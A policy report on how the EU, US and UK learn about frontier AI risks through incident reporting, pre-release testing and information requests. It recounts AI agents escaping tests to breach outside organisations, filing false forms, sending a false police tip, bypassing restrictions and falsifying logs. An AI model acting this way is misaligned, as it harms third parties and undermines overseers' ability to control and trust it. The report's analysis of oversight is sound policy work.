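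### Medicare, Anthropic and Google

In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, when OpenAI emailed a public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Australian government learned of the incident late, even though it was the victim, and responded by planning tighter regulation. In Europe, by contrast, the Commission had a designated office, a legal duty and a reporting template published in November 2025, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to it.

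In Anthropic's most serious disclosed case, one of its recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in the summer. If the Commission official's account is right, Anthropic told the Commission before the public. It is less clear whether it did so under Article 55. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, described both companies' disclosures to the AI Office as voluntary. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

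Anthropic also reported to the US government the visa applications that its model filed in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic took longer to report the false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. It told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

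Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. The state laws and the AI Act require the developer to report incidents, so when someone else runs the test, the first people to notice a breakout may have no duty to tell a government.

The table shows who received notice of each incident from the developer. A dash means that the accounts cited here mention no such notice.

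| Incident | AI Office or Commission | US federal agencies | Other governments and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki, spring | Report confirmed, date withheld | – | – |
| OpenAI, RubyGems, May | No formal report | – | – |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal, June | – | – | Australian government, September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July | Report, before OpenAI's public statement | – | – |
| Anthropic, three organisations, summer | Informed before publication | – | – |
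| Google, three companies, during an outside test | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, visa forms, May and August | – | Anthropic's own report | – |
| Anthropic, false police tip, July | – | – | Philadelphia police, October |

California does not appear in the table because no breakout had clearly met the state definition by the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta.

### Did OpenAI have to report in Europe?

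OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but sources disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack, and they cite the same article even though it concludes the opposite.

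The attack may not meet the law's definition of a serious incident, because it killed and injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and caused no obvious breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. But the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and OpenAI has signed a Code that gives it five days to report a serious breach. A company that signs the Code to show compliance would find it awkward to argue that an event reportable under the Code falls outside the law. Meta, which did not sign, could make that argument more easily.

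Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the models involved. Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, argues that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already available in Europe. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported that lawyers and lawmakers were unsure how this limit applies when a model leaves a contained test and affects real systems.

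The case for a duty to report is fairly strong in the Hugging Face incident, because a released model took part and the victim was a real company. It would be much weaker if the next breakout involved only an unreleased model. Developers usually run their hardest tests before release, often with safeguards switched off, so the exemption for unreleased models may cover the tests most likely to cause incidents. The AI Office has not accepted that the Act excludes these models, but Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

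### Why California received no report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face attack against the definition that all three states share. They ruled out the categories that require harm, then checked the conditions for the one that remained, deception.

They thought it possible that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the agents had bypassed its restrictions and used stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far below the law's benchmark of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

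Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified their logs. That finding considerably strengthens the case for deception, but California could still reasonably conclude that the attack did not demonstrate a higher catastrophic risk. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

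The definition is also somewhat circular. A company must know whether a model was deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it can tell whether it has to report, but an investigation would normally answer those questions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

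The reporting rules that take effect in New York and Illinois in January will not fix this, because they cover the same narrow set of events as California's. Their deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If the incidents of 2026 happened again in 2027, the companies could still argue that they did not have to report them to any of the three states.

### Widening the duty

Most proposals for reform would require reports about less harmful events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends covering near-misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases, specifying which data companies must preserve, and making it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face's experience supports the last proposal, because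 five days passed after its announcement before OpenAI publicly admitted that the agents were its own.

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected abilities and security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. They want regulators to be able to adjust the list of reportable events, since an event that is alarming now may be routine in two years.

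A wider duty would produce more reports, and an agency that receives hundreds of minor ones could overlook an important one. Companies might also have to write to regulators while they are still trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a simple notice at first and a fuller account later, and letting companies combine less urgent cases in periodic reports.

Legal liability is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report could reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help someone suing or prosecuting the company. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could escape the consequences of its carelessness by reporting promptly.

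None of this helps with incidents that the company has not noticed. Outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems cases, and Anthropic did not notice July's false police tip until late September. A reporting deadline is useful only if the company also monitors its agents well, so the federal practices on logs and evidence may matter as much as the definition of an incident. When a company does know about an incident, as OpenAI did for a month after discovering the Medicare breach, a duty to send a short first notice would prevent it from using its unfinished investigation as an excuse.

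## Testing models before release

Regular filings and incident reports give a government the developer's account of its models. When government staff test a model before release, they can check that account, try attacks the developer did not think of, and use classified knowledge the developer lacks.

Governments can also compare companies by giving every model the same tests, whereas each developer chooses which test results to put in its documents. UK AISI runs simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mythos was the first model to finish one of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue*. GPT-5.5 also passed 71.4 per cent of the institute's advanced tasks at expert level, and did better than Mythos on some measures. The British government could therefore see that a second company had reached a level similar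 to that of Mythos.

Tests can also reveal weaknesses that a company has missed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. AISI staff had got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks.

### What testers need

How much evaluators learn from a test depends on what the developer provides, including time. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, so evaluators who find nothing in a week may find something in a month.

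A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it mainly shows how easily a user could get around the refusals. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or defeated its protections. Developers frequently give CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

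Evaluators also work faster if they know how the model was trained and what the company's own testers found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says companies in the new federal reviews may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. Companies can decline to answer such questions in a voluntary system, though.

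### The Commerce Department's agreements

The American testing programme began with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have submitted models to the Commerce Department since 2024. Their agreements gave the department access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the first two agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

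By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the companies had not released. Staff from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported that the tests cover biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour that could be hard to control.

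The companies can leave whenever they like, and CAISI cannot force them to submit a model or stop them from releasing one. Meta, which was not among the five, became the third major developer in August to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

The public has learned less about the programme as it has grown. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil report in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Both steps make it harder for outsiders to judge how good the testing is, though neither reduces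 what the government knows.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made testing a political priority. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly. According to Heise's *Anthropic*, the model was available to twelve technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name, so that they could check their own software. US agencies reportedly also had access, and called in the heads of the largest banks to warn them.

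The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends government networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in a separate dispute. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to the model. The US government was therefore learning about the year's most worrying model, and influencing who else could use it, before it had a formal process for either.

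Executive Order 14409 created that process. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out roughly these steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
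3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. Since the partners get it before the public does, the government can have access more than a month before the public. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

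The order gives the central decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and can keep secrets, which may reassure companies. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, without an outside check. It proposed having federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already do secret work for the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers. The checks would take some time, but the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

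The Congressional Research Service warned that the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details in a voluntary framework. The White House said it met the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August its staff briefed companies on the framework. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

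There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and adversaries could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. However, the order does not classify the framework, which was supposed to include rules on confidentiality, the protection of companies' intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that unclassified material did not have to be broadcast to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

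Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had asked for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

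The secrecy also affects how much the government learns. Semafor noted in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that companies officials had not briefed could struggle to decide whether to take part. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covered, what criteria it used or who the trusted partners were. Without a list of participants, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is examining every leading developer's models or only those of the companies it already works with.

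### Export controls and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. This showed that the administration could force a firm to act as well as ask it to. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026.

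OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. OpenAI had shown the government its release plans and what the model could do. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

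Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, accepts that no single step created one. But it says the president now controls what a licensing authority would control: the standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the company can release it. It adds that the treatment of Anthropic frightened other companies into cooperating, so their participation is not truly voluntary.

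The administration's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as "a common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

The administration has the stronger legal argument. Under a licensing system, a company breaks the law if it releases a product without permission. No American rule requires permission to release an AI model, so a developer could legally skip the review.

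In practice the critics are closer to the truth, at least for models that officials consider dangerous. The government has forced one company to withdraw its models and persuaded another to delay a launch, and a developer planning a powerful new model has to take both cases into account. In September a senior official said that US government testing before allies receive a model is "our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with a review that companies are free to ignore. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of how the government will treat less alarming models.

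The Center for American Progress worries mainly about favouritism, because officials working in secret could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. It acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with judicial review.

The threat of export controls gives companies a strong reason to show the government their models, and may get officials more access than a weak reporting law would. But a licensing statute would normally list what an applicant has to submit, and this arrangement has no public list. Officials can press for answers about a model they already know is powerful, but may never hear about a problem they did not think to ask about. The threat could also discourage candour, because a company that reports an alarming test result now risks losing its launch date. That gives it some incentive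 to look less hard for such results.

### Britain's access and the first-look request

UK AISI cannot demand a model either, but it got direct access to Mythos in April and published its initial results. Heise reported that Politico had asked eight European cybersecurity authorities about the model, and only Germany's had been in contact with Anthropic. The company had held talks with the German authority but had not given it access. Ilves, writing for CEPA, attributed Britain's position to its secure testing processes and its close relationship with the United States. In 2024 the two governments agreed to share evaluation methods and exchange staff.

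In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared models with allies (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, City AM).

Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given UK AISI its latest model, Mythos 5.1, and said that access was initially limited to American organisations. It was working with the US government to extend access to others "as quickly as possible". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

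UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, but said it still had strong relationships with all the leading developers.

By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). American developers could again give Britain early access without defying the White House. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

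Britain lost early access to at least one important model because of a US government request that had no legal force. A British law requiring developers to submit models might not have helped much, because the US government could have imposed export controls instead.

### Europe's late access

Anthropic had kept Mythos off the European market, so neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, applied to it. The Commission could only monitor the situation and talk to the company.

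In May, OpenAI offered European businesses, governments and EU bodies, including the AI Office, access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for vetted cybersecurity teams. Agence Europe reported in *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) that the Commission welcomed the offer, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, could not yet say which body would receive the model. This uncertainty supports Ilves's complaint that Europe lacked an established testing body.

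Anthropic was less forthcoming and declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier told reporters that Anthropic's talks with the Commission were at a "different stage" from OpenAI's, according to Quartz (2026). He also said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, IAPP reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Decoder argued in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that until then, Europe's regulators depended on companies volunteering access.

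ENISA finally got access to Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews's *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had promised the access three months before, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The AI Office's new powers, which took effect a few weeks before ENISA got access, may have helped but were therefore probably not the main reason. The promise dates from around the time of the American export controls, which could explain part of the delay.

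ENISA's access also had limits. The agency was testing how well Mythos 5 finds vulnerabilities, which is useful for defending European networks. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so whatever it learned about the model's other risks would have to reach the AI Office. The EU still had no access to the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

The table shows which governments had access to five of the year's most important models. A dash means the accounts above mention no such access.

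| Model | US government | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Reported access by several agencies, including the NSA | Direct access, results published | None |
| GPT-5.5, spring | – | Tested | Offer of the Cyber version in May |
| GPT-5.6, June | Preview before launch | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | – | Tested before release | ENISA testing by September |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Involved in deciding who gets access | Not supplied by late September | Closed to the EU in September |

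### How far the United States leads

The United States is well ahead of the EU on early access to models, and somewhat ahead of Britain. Five of the largest developers have agreed to let the US government test their models, sometimes with safeguards removed and in classified facilities. In September it could also delay another government's tests by asking, an advantage neither the UK nor the EU has over it. Britain's technical work may be just as good, and UK AISI has published more of it, so the American lead is mostly in seeing models first.

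The lead is also narrower than it looks, because the 2026 framework is almost entirely about hacking. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 with the EU's public criteria. The thresholds also measure different things. The EU's main threshold is based on training compute, so it covers a powerful model whatever its strengths, while the American one depends only on cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the order.

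CAISI's agreements partly fill that gap, since its staff also test for biological and autonomy risks. The order does not cancel those agreements, but it moves the main federal focus to the NSA and cyber defence. It also set up a clearinghouse to collect software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, which suggests that it was meant more to protect networks than to monitor developers. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy, from making AI systems behave as intended to protecting them and the country from attack.

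Even on hacking, a benchmark of ability measures only whether a model can break into a computer system when told to. The incidents of 2026 raised the question of whether models will do so without being told, and to answer it, evaluators need to watch models work on long tasks in realistic conditions. The White House completed its framework only weeks after the first of these breaches became public, yet its tests concern models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

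GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of what a review before release can miss. The government knew the model's capabilities before the June launch and approved the broad release on 8 July. Eight days later, Hugging Face announced the attack by OpenAI's agents, some of which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials had been deciding whether outsiders could safely use the model, but the attack came from OpenAI's own use of it alongside a stronger, unreleased model.

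## Powers to demand information

A government usually can't learn how a company uses its models internally without asking, and the company can decline to answer unless the law requires it to.

When a government waits for a report, the developer decides whether an event meets the legal definition and what to write about it. With a compulsory request, officials choose the subject and the deadline. They can ask for original records instead of a summary, put the same questions to several companies, and follow up on vague answers. But officials need to know enough to ask, and until outside researchers found the posts on the German wiki, no official had a reason to demand records about them.

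In the United States, a company that knowingly gives a federal agency false information on an important matter commits a crime, even if it volunteered the information. Under voluntary arrangements, the government can therefore already punish companies for lying, but not for declining to provide information.

### The AI Act's powers in order

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, a series of powers over developers of general-purpose models. It would normally use them in this order:

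1. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation a developer must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
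3. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can impose these fines for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the Act's main rules. It could therefore fine a developer heavily for a misleading answer even if the model turned out to be safe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

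The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before any of the first three steps. It was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its powers began, according to Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Sources disagree about how far these powers go. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were its strongest power. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reported that it could restrict access. Article 93 supports Stan, but the Commission cannot block a model itself and would have to instruct the developer to do so, then fine it if it refused. Scannell's stronger argument was that a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available on the internet. Stan also reported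 that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not say so, and the Act's exemption for research makes it doubtful.

Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission relies on documents, written answers and the model itself. The articles do not let it force executives to testify or search a company's offices, as it can when it suspects a cartel.

### Simple requests and binding decisions

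According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The term comes from EU competition law, which has two kinds of request. With a simple request, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer but not for failing to answer. With a request made by formal decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can also fine it for failing to do so.

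The Commission seems to be following a similar sequence for AI. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. But the AI Act does not divide requests into two kinds, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any of them, so treating a "simple" request as optional would be a legal risk.

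### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. They fell into two groups.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many had published little or nothing. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to companies that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions.

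A smaller group, made up of some developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety and security:

- how they protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by an AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it

These questions cover some details that the regular filings leave vague. For example, a model report must mention any outside evaluators, but the AI Office can now ask how much those evaluators were allowed to see. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the questions to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. She did not name the recipients.

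She gave more detail on 9 October in a speech to the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office and can ask the Commission to send a request. Constantin reported that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. According to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny, the experts told Virkkunen that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. If they are right, the AI Office will need to ask companies about incidents, not just wait for them to report.

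### From requests to planned investigations

By 9 October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX.

It is not entirely clear whether this was a second round of requests. Virkkunen's October speeches described the same subjects as the August questions. But Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wrote to the two companies in October to ask for more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Those questions are specific enough to suggest a separate round.

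Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said in October that the EU was "investigating" both companies, and other outlets repeated it, but this was true only in the sense that officials were asking questions. The Commission can request information from a company it does not suspect of wrongdoing, as it did in some of the August letters. Formal proceedings would mean that it was examining a suspected breach and might issue preliminary findings and a fine.

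On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies had therefore answered by early December, but the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, ordered any measures or imposed any fine. The replies are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the Commission learned.

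### Does the Act cover testing?

The Commission can request information only to check compliance with the Act, so a company might refuse to answer questions about work covered by the exemption for research and testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic replied, so no court has had to decide whether a company can refuse on those grounds.

Scannell argues that the exemption covers both companies' incidents because they happened during testing. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews. He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service, and said the law's drafters had never envisaged such escapes.

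The Commission and its supporters have offered several replies, which rest on different parts of the law.

One argument is that the exemption for testing ends when a model escapes. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told MLex that the Act could not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

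This makes sense as policy, but the text only partly supports it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental breakout hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data.

The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each case separately. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, partly support this view. Recital 97 says that a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that relied on an unreleased model to run or build its commercial products might therefore be covered. This reasoning is harder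 to apply to a test of hacking ability.

A third argument, from Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission could most easily argue this about a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developer has a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had raised the opposite concern about the uncertainty, warning fellow scientists that the exceptions did not fit the way they now worked and that they might have to comply with the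 Act without realising it.

The exemption matters less for most of the August questions. A company that sells a model in Europe has to answer questions about how it secures and monitors that model, regardless of the Act's rules on testing. The dispute is mainly about the strongest unreleased models, which governments know least about.

### What American authorities can already demand

No US federal law gives an agency a general power to question frontier developers about safety, as the EU's AI Office has. But several authorities can demand information for other purposes. The table compares their powers with the EU's.

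| Power | What it is for | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act survey | Studying industries that national defence relies on | A fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order under section 6(b) | Studying business practices, without suspecting a breach of the law | A penalty of a few hundred dollars a day, and a court can order an answer |
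| FTC civil investigative demand | Investigating possible breaches, such as unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC can ask a court to enforce it |
| Congressional subpoena | Informing legislation and oversight | Contempt proceedings |
| State attorney general's demand | Enforcing state law, often on consumer protection | A state court can order compliance |
| EU request under Article 91 | Checking compliance with the AI Act | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

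The Defense Production Act gives the US government the powers closest to the AI Office's on catastrophic risks. President Trump ended the reporting programme that relied on it, but the statute remains. A president could order another survey like the one in January 2024 and include questions about unreleased models. But the Commerce Department would again have to tie its questions to the defence industry, and the survey power expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

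The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has used section 6(b) on AI companies at least twice. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. FTC staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had gained rights such as a share of revenue and some control over their AI partners, which had to spend much of the money on the investors' computing services. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It asked how the companies tested and monitored for harm.

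These orders show that the FTC can get confidential details from frontier developers without accusing them of anything. It could use the same power to study how companies contain their agents, as long as it treated this as a question about business practices. Federal paperwork rules make it harder for an agency to send identical questions to ten or more companies, but there are probably no more than ten American frontier developers. Speed is a bigger drawback, because a study that takes a year would be of little use after a breakout.

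### The FTC's investigation

In 2026 the FTC took a more confrontational approach. It began investigating AI companies in the summer and confirmed the investigation at the end of September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, and the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

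On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC sent its demands about seven weeks after the AI Office's first requests, but unlike the AI Office, it can compel executives to answer questions directly. However, it must connect its investigation to consumer harm. It can ask whether a company misled customers about the safety of its products, but would find it harder to justify questions about an unreleased model that no customer has used. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Act directly requires developers to address loss of control and cyberattacks. The AI Office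 can therefore ask about those risks without first finding that a customer was misled.

A company that receives a civil investigative demand also knows that the FTC may be gathering evidence for a lawsuit, so it is likely to answer through lawyers and volunteer nothing. Politics may make companies more guarded still. Anthropic had warned investors that the government would probably keep scrutinising it disproportionately, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The FTC has not said what it has learned.

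### Congress and the states

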